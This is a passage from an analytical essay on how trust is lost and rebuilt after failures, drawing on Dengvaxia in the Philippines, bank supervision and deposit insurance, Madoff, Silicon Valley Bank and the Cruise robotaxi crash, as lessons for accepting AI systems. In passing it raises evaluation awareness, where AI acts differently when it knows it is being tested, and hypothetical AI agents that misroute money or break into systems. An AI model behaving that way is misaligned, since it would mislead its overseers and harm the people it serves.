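Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, worked out what this probably meant for the Philippines, assuming that 85 percent of the vaccinated children had already had dengue. Suppose that, without the vaccine, 1,000 of these children would have gone to the hospital with dengue over five years. On the paper's estimates, about 310 would do so with it:

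- About 180 would be children who had already had dengue and whom the vaccine failed to protect.
- About 90 would be children who had never had dengue and would have become ill anyway.
- About 40 would be children whom the vaccine itself had put in the hospital, or 13 percent of the total.

The vaccine therefore prevented about 18 hospitalizations for each one it caused. For severe dengue the ratio was about 10 to 1, and the vaccine caused 28 percent of the severe cases that still occurred. These figures are rough, partly because they depend on how many of the children had already had dengue. If only 70 percent had, the vaccine would account for 20 percent of the hospitalizations. It is also unclear whether children who received one or two doses faced the same risk as those who received all three.

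Neither parents nor doctors could find out which group a hospitalized child belonged to, and many people assumed the worst. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* (Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 19 policymakers who had worked through the crisis. A viral Facebook post called the program a genocide of Filipino children, and the Public Attorney's Office investigated one child's death with a televised autopsy. A new government had taken office since the program began, and some of its officials claimed that children had died because a corrupt previous government had adopted the vaccine. Department of Health staff often could not respond, because they were under legal investigation or lacked the information to do so.

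Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2018), in *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare*, compared a new survey of 1,500 people with one from 2015. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important had fallen from 93 to 32 percent, that they are safe from 82 to 21 percent, and that they are effective from 82 to 22 percent. Some people may have moved only from strong to mild agreement, but behavior changed as well. Policymakers told Reñosa and colleagues that mothers feared a measles campaign was a ruse to give their children Dengvaxia again. One said that participation in a deworming program, which involved no vaccine, had dropped from 63 to 32 percent.

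Vaccination rates fell, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. In 2019 the Philippines lost the polio-free status it had held for about 20 years. Dengvaxia was probably not the only cause, since the vaccination program already had staff shortages and poor logistics.

Confidence partly recovered. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) estimated that by the end of 2019 strong agreement was still about 23 points below its 2015 level on all three questions. The estimates come from a statistical model and have wide margins of error, so the loss on safety could have been anywhere from 6 to 40 points. Belief that vaccines are important had recovered more than belief that they are safe.

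### Why the reactions differed

The asymmetry principle predicts a slow recovery in both countries, but only the Philippines had one. Part of the reason may be that the Cutter incident ended. Most of the vaccinated children who became ill did so within two weeks of the injection. By late summer parents could see that the reformed vaccine was not paralyzing anyone, and NORC thought this explained why fear had declined. With Dengvaxia, the extra risk appeared only about two years after the first dose, so hundreds of thousands of families had to wait without knowing whether their child was in danger. Better manufacturing and testing had fixed the polio vaccine. The fix for Dengvaxia was to vaccinate only children who tested positive for past dengue infection, which did nothing for those who had already received it.

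Who announced the failure also mattered. In 1955 health officials found the failure, named the company within days and issued regular reports on the cases, so the public could see that officials were looking for failures. In the Philippines, the announcement came from Sanofi, the company that sold the vaccine, 19 months after the program began. Sanofi had found the risk through its own reanalysis and acted responsibly in disclosing it. But the public also learned from the announcement that the government had vaccinated hundreds of thousands of children without knowing about the risk.

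Politicians attacked the authorities in both countries. In 1955 a US senator suggested firing the health secretary, Oveta Culp Hobby, for "gross incompetency," and she resigned in July, citing her husband's health. But the American dispute was largely about who had mismanaged a vaccine that both parties wanted. President Eisenhower publicly expressed confidence in the vaccine, and NORC found that Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to blame the government for the delays. In the Philippines, critics used the vaccine as evidence against the previous government, so officials who defended it seemed to be taking a side.

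The American press helped keep people calm, though not always in a way that served them well. *More complicated than I thought, part 3* finds that the New York Times's coverage in those months went out of its way to play down the concerns. One article suggested that the children who fell ill might already have been infected. Better reporting might have reduced some of the trust that survived in 1955.

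There is little sign that Americans were more forgiving because they had been better warned. Officials had told them that the vaccine would not always prevent polio, but not that it might cause polio. The Surgeon General called the vaccine entirely safe and then suspended the program. Filipinos had not heard much about risk either. Wachinger, Reñosa and colleagues (2025), in *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, examined 28 Philippine television broadcasts about vaccines from before the announcement and found that in 22 of them nobody commented explicitly on safety.

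The polio vaccine and Dengvaxia may have differed more in how easily people could see their benefits than in how well people knew the diseases. Polio had paralyzed more than 21,000 Americans in 1952, and a 1954 Gallup poll found that more people knew about the vaccine trial than could give the president's full name. Filipinos also knew dengue well, with more than 130,000 suspected cases and 561 deaths in the first seven months of 2019. American polio cases fell by half in 1956, then by almost two-thirds in 1957. The hospitalizations that Dengvaxia prevented could be seen only in researchers' estimates, while television showed mothers holding photographs of children who had died.

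Two cases that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference mattered most. Even the outcomes are hard to compare, because NORC asked parents about their plans for one vaccine, while Larson and colleagues asked adults about vaccines in general. Comparing countries that used the same vaccine is more informative. Brazil, Mexico, El Salvador and Costa Rica had also introduced Dengvaxia, and Reñosa and colleagues report that none had a similar outcry. This suggests that the defect alone did not cause the collapse and that Philippine politics probably played a large part. But this comparison is also limited, because only Brazil among the four had used Dengvaxia in a public immunization program, and only in part of the country, so fewer families in those countries had reason to be afraid.

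### Experiments on candor

If officials had told Philippine parents in 2016 that the trials had left a question open, fewer might have agreed to the vaccine, but the 2017 announcement would have been less of a shock. Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested part of this idea by giving Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but protected their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take it.

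Admitting uncertainty does not affect everyone's trust in the same way. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in the United States. In one, about 600 people rated how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were, then read a message saying either that the vaccines were linked to a form of facial paralysis or that they were not. Half of the messages also said that the evidence was uncertain. The other experiment used the same design with 1,001 people and a claim about whether hurricanes had become more frequent.

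In both experiments, admitting uncertainty raised trust among people who already disagreed with the message and lowered it among people who already agreed. A health authority that admits uncertainty about a vaccine's safety may therefore gain some trust from skeptics and lose some from supporters. Supporters who read that the evidence for safety was uncertain also became more inclined to believe that the vaccine was harmful, so officials have reason to worry that candor will reduce vaccination.

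These experiments measured reactions to a single message, and no participant later learned that the vaccine had hurt someone. They therefore cannot show whether an early warning reduces the loss of trust after a failure, which is the most important question for Dengvaxia and for AI developers, including OpenAI, that disclose what their systems have done. Some indirect evidence suggests that withholding information can increase distrust. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61 percent felt that key information had been missing. But people do not always judge correctly why they changed their minds, and the survey left out everyone whom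 the same messages had persuaded.

### When the checkers change and the vaccines do not

Trust can also break down when the product has not changed. Since 1964 a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, has recommended which Americans should receive which vaccines, and when. In June 2025 the US health secretary dismissed all 17 of its members and began appointing replacements, some with far less experience of vaccines, according to The Saturday Evening Post. The dismissals did not alter the vaccines in American clinics, but they removed a reason for people to rely on them.

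If people believe that the committee's new members would recommend a bad vaccine as readily as a good one, a recommendation should no longer make them more confident, just as approval from a regulator that reads only the developer's file adds nothing. A refusal to recommend a vaccine would be equally uninformative, so people who had relied on the committee to warn them of a bad vaccine would lose that protection.

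Most people cannot check whether the dismissal made the committee more or less reliable. Those who thought the former members were too close to drug companies could see it as restoring the committee's independence, while those who thought the new members shared the secretary's opinions could conclude that the committee was no longer independent. If each camp then trusts only the committee that its own side appointed, no committee can reassure the whole public.

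The episode shows that two of the five conditions for reasonable acceptance can conflict. Checkers should have no stake in the result, and a publicly answerable body should be able to stop a deployment. But an official accountable to voters may use that authority to replace the checkers with people who will give a particular answer. Fixed terms and a rule that members can be removed only for misconduct would make this harder, but they would also make it harder to replace a bad committee.

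### The five conditions and who pays

Neither the polio program of 1955 nor the dengue program met all five conditions when children received the vaccines:

| Condition | United States, 1955 | Philippines, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant safety record | A huge trial, but under stricter testing than the vaccine on sale | Large trials, but without separate results for children who had never had dengue |
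| Checkers with no stake | Manufacturers tested their own vaccine until May | Sanofi carried out the decisive reanalysis itself |
| Enough access to find a failure | Poor before the failure, very good after it | Poor until a new blood test existed |
| Power to stop | Used within weeks of the first injections | Used promptly, but only after more than 830,000 children had received a dose |
| Disclosure and compensation | Fast disclosure, and payment through the courts | Disclosure by the company, and extra medical care |

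The power to stop vaccination was much more useful in 1955 than in the Philippines. Cutter's vaccine caused harm quickly, so withdrawing it prevented most of the harm further doses would have done. Philippine officials also acted promptly once they learned of the risk, but the children at risk had already received the vaccine. A public body's power to halt a deployment protects people only if the harm becomes visible before too many have been exposed.

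Compensation has changed most since then. The Cutter ruling spared families from proving negligence, but they still had to sue. Soon after the verdict, 44 more people were preparing claims worth about $10 million, TIME's *Cutter in Court* reported. Companies facing such claims may prefer to stop making vaccines. In 1986 Congress created a program that pays for injuries out of a tax on vaccines. Claimants do not have to prove fault, and for certain injuries that appear soon enough after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine was the cause.

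The Philippines instead gave vaccinated children priority treatment in government hospitals, extra monitoring and free medicines, although policymakers complained that this took resources from other child health programs. Prosecutors charged officials and company executives, but none of the charges had led to a conviction by 2022.

Lawsuits would have worked badly for these families even under a rule like the one in the Cutter case. A court normally requires a claimant to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Based on estimates by Flasche and colleagues, the chance that Dengvaxia caused any particular vaccinated child's hospitalization was about 13 percent. Proof that the child had never had dengue before vaccination would raise that chance to only about 31 percent, or to 57 percent if the illness was severe. Only families with both a severe case and such proof could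 expect to win. Most would lose, even though the vaccine had certainly injured some of the children. A no-fault fund could pay all the families. In the earlier example, that would mean compensating 310 families to reach the 40 whose children the vaccine had harmed.

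## Banks and financial regulators: guarantees in place of inspection

Deposit insurance is a promise made in advance, whereas a vaccine injury fund pays people after they are harmed. Because of that promise, depositors need to know less about their bank before they trust it with their money. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, covers up to $250,000 for each depositor at each bank. Someone with $5,000 in a checking account therefore has no reason to ask what the bank does with it.

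A depositor could hardly find out whether a bank is sound. Most of a bank's assets are loans, and their value depends on whether thousands of borrowers will repay. Even the bank, which has seen the borrowers' incomes and payment histories, has to estimate that value. Its published accounts give totals that only a specialist could interpret, and no specialist would do that work for one checking account.

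When a bank fails, the FDIC repays insured depositors from a fund that banks finance through premiums and the government backs. This shifts the loss from depositors to other banks and, in an extreme case, to taxpayers. Insurance also makes banks less careful, because insured depositors will keep lending them money at low interest rates however they use it. Someone therefore still has to inspect banks on behalf of the fund, but small depositors get their money back even if the inspectors do a bad job.

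### How a run ruins a sound bank

Insurance also prevents failures that distrust alone can cause. Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 in a bank. The bank holds $20,000 in cash, plus loans that will bring in $90,000 if it waits for the borrowers to repay. It owes $100,000 and has $110,000, so it is sound. But if it has to sell loans quickly, it gets only 70 cents on the dollar, partly because the buyers cannot judge the loans either.

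1. A false rumor leads 20 people to withdraw their money. The bank pays them and has no cash left.
2. To pay the next person $1,000, the bank must sell loans worth about $1,430. Each further withdrawal costs it about $430.
3. By the 44th withdrawal, these losses have used up the bank's $10,000 margin. It could no longer repay everyone who is left, even if every remaining borrower paid in full. The rumor has come true.
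4. After 83 withdrawals the bank has nothing left, and the last 17 depositors get nothing.

A depositor who knows that a rumor about their bank is false should still hurry to withdraw if enough other people are likely to do so. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modeled this in 1983, showing that the same bank can survive or collapse depending only on what depositors expect of one another. A guarantee that everyone believes removes the reason to run, so in the model it never has to pay out. The American record fits reasonably well. More than 9,000 banks failed in the four years before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and nine failed that year. Insurance wasn't the only reason for the drop, because the government had already closed many weak banks in 1933 and the economy was recovering.

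Although distrust can make a solvent bank insolvent, it cannot make an aligned model misaligned. It could still ruin the developer's business, and a developer whose customers leave may have to shut its model down or cut the staff who monitor it. But an AI company's customers have less reason than bank depositors to leave just because others are leaving, since they are not usually competing for limited funds.

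When a finance minister calms depositors, the banks become safer, so officials have some reason to reassure the public about banks even when the evidence is thin. They do not have that reason with an AI model, because reassuring the public does not change the model.

### The paid checkers of 2008

Investors who buy bonds have no deposit insurance, and before 2008 many of them relied on credit ratings instead. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, dominated the business. The issuer of a bond, which wanted a high rating, chose the agency and paid it. An issuer that disliked one agency's view could go to another. In the market for mortgage securities, a few investment banks brought in so much of the work that losing one of them would hurt an agency's revenue.

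To make a mortgage security, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers. Losses from defaults fell on the bottom layer first and the top layer last. The rating agencies gave the top layers triple-A, the same grade they gave the safest governments and companies, which meant they considered default extremely unlikely.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported that Moody's gave its triple-A rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A that year. Later research by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that losses, as opposed to downgrades, were modest on average for triple-A securities backed directly by home loans. But banks had borrowed heavily against such securities because lenders treated them as nearly as safe as cash. When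 lenders began to doubt the ratings, they demanded their money back, and the banks faced a run by other financial firms.

The conflict of interest was real, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings held up much better. The agencies had rated corporate bonds for most of a century. They had far less experience with the new mortgage securities, and their models gave too little weight to the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. Investors trusted the grades on mortgage securities because the same grades had been reliable for corporate bonds. A matching grade from a second agency added little assurance, because both agencies had used similar assumptions and the same issuer had paid them.

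### Trust after the crisis

In a survey from the end of December 2008, described in City Journal by the economists behind it, 52 percent of Americans said they had lost trust in banks since September. Global Custodian's *Only 22 Percent Of Americans Trust Current Financial System* reports that 11 percent of respondents had withdrawn money from a bank and kept it as cash. A year later, according to the Kellogg School (2010), 23 percent trusted the financial system, up from 20 percent. But the first reports of the 2008 survey put the earlier figure at 22 percent, so trust may have barely improved.

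Gallup (2026) has asked Americans every year how much confidence they have in banks. The share answering "a great deal" or "quite a lot" was 53 percent in 2004, 41 percent in 2007 and 22 percent in 2009. It reached a low of 21 percent in 2012, rose to 38 percent in 2020, and had fallen to 28 percent by June 2026. Part of the recent weakness has little to do with banks, because confidence in most American institutions is near the lowest level Gallup has recorded in more than four decades.

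The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank and a supervisor of many banks, went through something similar. The share of Americans who told Gallup it was doing an excellent or good job fell from 53 percent in 2003 to 30 percent in 2009, recovered to 49 percent by 2017, then fell to 32 percent by 2024. Gallup's *CDC Tops Agency Ratings; Federal Reserve Board Lowest* (2009) warns that the first fall may have reflected the state of the economy more than anything the Fed did as a regulator. The same caution applies to the second, which coincided with high inflation.

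Confidence in banks recovered better in other countries. Gallup's *Trust in Banks Recovers Nearly 20 Years After Crisis* (2026) tracks confidence in financial institutions in the 25 countries that the crisis hit hardest. The median fell from 57 percent before the crisis to 37 percent in 2012, then rose to 63 percent in 2025. In Ireland, confidence fell 43 points in one year, reached 13 percent in 2011, and has since risen to 64 percent. EEAG (2010), a European group of economists, had expected the damage to last a long time unless governments and banks took steps to rebuild trust. Many governments tightened their rules, but Gallup finds that confidence in banks rose roughly in step with how comfortably people felt they were living on their incomes. As with Japanese support for reactors when energy became expensive, people may have changed their minds for reasons that had little to do with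 safety.

### The stress test of 2009

In early 2009 nobody outside the largest American banks knew how much more those banks would lose. To measure it, regulators examined the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system, according to Fed chairman Ben Bernanke's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists did the work.

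The test concerned capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before any depositor or lender loses anything. The regulators wrote two scenarios for the next two years, one in line with forecasts and one with a deeper recession. Each bank estimated its losses in both, and the examiners questioned the estimates and compared them across banks. The regulators published their method in April and the results for each bank, by name, on May 7. In the worse scenario the 19 banks would together lose about $600 billion, and ten of them needed to raise a total of about $75 billion in new capital, including about $34 billion for Bank of America.

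The banks had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury had promised to supply it to any that could not get it from private investors. Nine of the ten managed without further help. The tenth, GMAC, a lender once owned by General Motors, took government money.

Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied how bank shares moved around the announcements. They found that investors had already mostly worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares of banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse, so publication gave investors new information. The backstop probably mattered too, because the government announced it in February and bank shares began to recover in March, two months before the results came out. All 19 banks had both the published test and the backstop, so we cannot tell from their experience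 how much each one helped.

Europe offers a rough comparison. In July 2010 European regulators published a test of 91 banks, and only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed. Four months later Ireland had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The European test was also too lenient, but that may be partly because Europe lacked a convincing backstop. A regulator that announces a shortfall nobody can cover may start a run, so it has a strong reason to pass every bank, and a pass is then weak evidence that a bank is sound. The American regulators could fail ten banks because the Treasury was ready to cover the shortfalls, and those failures made the other nine results believable.

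None of this did much to raise the general public's confidence in banks. Gallup found that 22 percent of Americans were confident in banks a month after the results, and 23 percent in each of the next two years. Insured depositors had no need to follow the test, which was aimed at the investors and lenders who could lose money. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) argues that capital reassures creditors and trading partners as well as depositors.

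Stress tests have since become routine, which creates a problem much like evaluation awareness in AI. In 2009 the regulators used the banks' accounts from the end of 2008, which the banks could no longer rearrange to suit the test. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that the Fed will now publish details of its models and scenarios every year for public comment. That should make the test fairer and let outsiders catch errors, but it also lets a bank choose assets that do well in the test, whether or not they would do well in a real crisis.

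### Madoff and the advisers who had done nothing wrong

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, took money from thousands of clients and used later clients' deposits to pay earlier ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated his firm. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, gave the SEC evidence of the fraud three times, starting in 2000, but the agency acted only in December 2008, after Madoff's sons had turned him in.

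After receiving warnings about Madoff, the SEC opened several examinations and investigations, but its inspector general later found that none was thorough or competent. Staff never properly checked his claimed trades with an outside party, though a single inquiry could have exposed him. The inspector general found no evidence that the SEC had become too close to the industry, as Japan's nuclear regulators had before 2011. The SEC had the legal power to get the information it needed, but did not know how to use that power.

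Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (*Trust Busting*, 2018) used the Madoff case to measure how distrust spreads to people who have done nothing wrong. From court papers, they obtained the names and addresses of more than 10,000 victims, who were concentrated in places such as southeast Florida and the Northeast. They then followed 3,951 investment advisers from 2006 to 2010, leaving out Madoff's firm and any that had allegedly invested with him. If the fraud damaged trust in advisers generally, advisers near many victims should have lost more business after December 2008 than advisers near few. Before that date, business had followed similar trends in the two groups.

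Advisers whose office ZIP codes averaged at least one Madoff victim later managed about 6.7 percent less money than they otherwise would have. Gurun and colleagues estimate that investors withdrew about $363 billion across the industry. The victims' own losses could explain less than 5 percent of that, so most of the money belonged to people Madoff had not defrauded. Advisers with clients in the worst-affected regions were over 40 percent more likely to close, though closures were rare to begin with. The withdrawals showed no sign of reversing four years later.

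Gurun and colleagues still found the effect when they compared advisers within the same state and year, and when they matched advisers by the age, wealth and religious makeup of their areas. They ran these checks because the financial crisis, an obvious alternative explanation, struck at the same time, and Madoff's victims were older and richer than average. The effect was also very local. Deposits rose at bank branches near the victims, but this effect faded within about ten miles, which suggests that people reacted more to what had happened to their neighbors than to the national news.

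Some of this caution was sensible. Clients withdrew the most from advisers who resembled Madoff, for example by pooling their clients' money. But they withdrew less from advisers who also offered financial planning, which is harder to defend, because regular conversations about retirement make clients feel they know an adviser without showing whether the money is there. Many of Madoff's victims had trusted him because he belonged to their community.

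At least 27 percent of the withdrawals ended up in bank deposits, at a time when barely a fifth of Americans had much confidence in banks. Gurun and colleagues did not test why people chose banks, and people may also have chosen deposits because they are safer than shares. Still, it looks as if many people moved their savings from advisers they no longer trusted to banks they did not trust either, because keeping money in a bank required less trust.

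### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies, and about 94 percent of its deposits were above the insured limit. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and said it needed new capital. The next day customers withdrew about $40 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for $100 billion more the day after, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Regulators closed the bank on March 10. Two days later the government promised to protect all its deposits, including the uninsured ones.

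The bank was unsound, not just the victim of a rumor. The fall in the value of its bonds had wiped out nearly all of its capital on paper, and anyone could have seen this in its published accounts. But most of the depositors with millions at stake either did not look or did not act until everyone else did.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised the bank, reviewed its own conduct within seven weeks. It blamed the bank's managers first, but it also concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to get the ones they found fixed. It added that supervision had become less effective because of looser rules, which the Fed adopted in 2019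 after Congress changed the law.

That report was frank for a self-assessment, but Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision at the Fed, had long wanted an outside review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that the first review was internal and hurried, and that a firm called Starling is leading the new one. According to EconoTimes, Starling's early findings are that supervisors knew or should have known of the weaknesses by March 2022 and that nobody was clearly responsible for acting. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* says Starling blamed a cautious culture and scattered decision-making. Starling did not blame the 2018 law.

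Outsiders can learn something from the two reviews even though they cannot judge either one. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in June 2026, senators wrote that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the official behind the 2019 rules, and that Bowman had voted for those rules. Both reviews therefore come from people with some interest in whether the rules are blamed. But the reviewers agree that the Fed could have seen the problem and did not get it fixed. This is probably true, because they disagree about much else and the finding criticizes the Fed, which commissioned both reviews.

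Public trust barely changed. Confidence in banks was 27 percent in June 2022 and 26 percent in June 2023, three months after the collapse. The Fed's rating slipped from 37 to 36 percent between September 2022 and September 2023. Both changes are well within Gallup's margin of error of about four points. Trust may have been too low to fall much further, and it may also have helped that no depositor lost money.

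### How banking does on the five conditions

Banking is strongest on compensation. No depositor has lost insured money since 1934, and claimants need to prove only their balance, not how the bank failed or who was at fault. Banking is much weaker on disclosure. American supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so SVB's customers learned about the bank's 31 open findings only after it collapsed. Supervisors can defend this confidentiality because announcing a weakness could start a run.

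Regulators also have the power to close a bank within a day, but they closed Silicon Valley Bank only after a run on it had started.

Bank supervisors have far better access than any outside evaluator of AI, because they can routinely examine a bank's books and question its staff. But at Silicon Valley Bank they saw the danger and didn't get it fixed, and at Madoff's firm the SEC never made the call that could have exposed the fraud. Access helps a supervisor find a failure, but doesn't provide the skill or will to act on it.

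The rating agencies were not independent enough, because their customers were the firms they rated. Public supervisors have done better. Insured deposits have a good safety record, even though banks have failed in large numbers several times in the past century. The purpose of the guarantee is to let depositors reasonably rely on the record of insured deposits and ignore that of the banks.

### What a guarantee for AI could cover

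A similar guarantee might let people accept an AI system without judging whether it is aligned. If a bank's AI agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, someone can put it back. If an agency's model wrongly refuses a benefit, the agency can pay what it owes with interest. If an agent breaks into a company's systems, the company can recover the cost of repairs. Each case has an identifiable victim and a loss that money can more or less make up for.

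Even these claims would be harder to settle than a claim for a lost deposit. Someone harmed by an AI agent may have to show that the agent caused the loss, and the developer usually holds the records. The guarantor could pay for certain kinds of harm without proof of cause, as the American vaccine program does. It would also have to be able to pay many claims at once. An insurer can cover house fires because few houses burn at the same time, but a fault in a model that thousands of firms use could affect all of them within hours. Probably only a government could back a guarantee that large, as governments do for banks.

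A guarantee also makes users willing to deploy AI in which they have less confidence. In the earlier calculation, a loss of nine times the gain made deployment worthwhile only above 90 percent confidence. If a guarantor covers eight-ninths of that loss, the user's own loss equals the gain, so the user will deploy above 50 percent. The threshold for society as a whole is still 90 percent, because the guarantor bears the rest of the loss. Deposit insurance similarly makes banks more willing to take risks, but it also prevents runs, which reduces the total damage. A guarantee for AI would reduce the total damage only if it made developers more careful.

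A guarantee could give the developer a reason to reduce risk if the developer had to pay part of every claim, or if premiums rose with risk. But the guarantor would have to estimate the risk, and it can't verify alignment any better than other outsiders can. It could price small, frequent failures from experience, but it would have little evidence for pricing rare and severe ones, much like the agencies that rated mortgage securities.

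A financial guarantee cannot make up for some harms. Money can support the family of someone who has died but cannot compensate the person. Nobody can make private medical records secret again after an agent has leaked them. Compensation also cannot give an official the authority to use a model. No sum would be enough if people lost the ability to correct or switch off a powerful system.

Deposit insurance works partly because it has a limit, so everyone knows in advance how much of a loss the insurer will cover. AI deployments could be limited in the same way. For example, a bank might cap the amount an agent can move each day, with a guarantee that covers all of it, so that customers would not have to trust the model or the people who tested it. This approach cannot justify an unlimited deployment, because nobody can promise to cover a loss of unknown size.

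## Driverless cars: judging an AI by its record

Nobody can cap the harm a driverless car might do to a pedestrian the way a bank can cap the amount of money an AI agent moves in a day. Outsiders cannot inspect how the car decides when to brake, and even its engineers can't fully explain the trained models involved. But these cars drive millions of miles in public, and American companies must report their crashes to the government, so people can judge the system by its results without understanding how it works.

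In 2023 the two leading robotaxi companies in the United States were Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. That August the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023) allowed both to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any time of day. Less than eight weeks later, a Cruise car dragged a woman along the street.

### The Cruise crash

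On the evening of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a downtown intersection and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic, as it was designed to do after a side impact, and dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet.

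The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told officials, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. By the morning after the dragging, more than 100 employees had been told about it, and it appears in the notes from one internal meeting as "the biggest issue." Cruise then briefed the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationally, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. At each briefing an engineer tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but his internet connection kept failing. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, because they planned to show the video without describing it and wait for questions.

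That afternoon Cruise showed the same video to the city's transport, police and fire officials, and this time the connection worked. The officials saw the car move off again, asked about it, and had the video replayed up to half a dozen times. The DMV eventually learned of the dragging from another agency.

The written reports Cruise sent NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash also left out the dragging. Reporters saw a video that ended before the Cruise car touched the woman. Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) quotes a message from a company spokesman: "We have no obligation to share anything with the press."

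### The crash and the omission

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24 and gave two reasons. The car's behavior suggested that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to an accident involving a pedestrian, and Cruise had not mentioned the dragging, which made it harder for the DMV to judge whether the vehicles were safe.

The timing of the suspension doesn't show whether the DMV acted because of the dragging or because Cruise had not disclosed it. The DMV knew about the crash for three weeks before it acted, but for part of that time it did not know about the dragging. It learned of the dragging and of Cruise's omission at about the same time. The dragging alone might have been enough for a suspension.

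The consequences afterward are easier to separate. Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and, within about a month of the crash, had developed a software update that would have kept the car still. The omission was harder to put right. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and three authorities imposed penalties, all of them for what Cruise had reported rather than how its car had driven:

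- The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information (Claims Journal (2024) gives the calculation).
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and a consent order, as Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reported.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine and agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise met certain terms.

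These fines add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of Cruise's size. Losing the permit did Cruise far more harm, because it could no longer carry passengers in its home city. A company deciding whether to disclose an accident has more to fear from the regulator's power to stop its cars than from the fines.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition, and did not mention the crash. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports that Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million. GM might have given up anyway, but a year of lost business and a damaged reputation probably weakened the case for continuing.

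It is still unclear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and found no proof of an intention to mislead regulators. It pointed out that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which would have been odd if Cruise wanted to hide the dragging. But Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and it did not interview the regulators. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise later accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. A company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission does not settle the question either.

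The CPUC nevertheless turned down calls for an independent investigation and relied on the report that Cruise had paid for, according to SFist (2024). The report harshly criticized Cruise's leaders, which is some evidence that the firm that wrote it was not simply protecting its client. But on the question where a favorable answer mattered most to Cruise, the public had only that firm's word.

### Waymo's figures and who produced them

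Waymo's record is much longer. In September 2026 the company claimed that its driverless cars had had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

Those two numbers imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance and that Waymo had about 185. With counts that large, chance alone would move the 82 percent by only about three points either way, but an error in the comparison with human drivers could move it much more.

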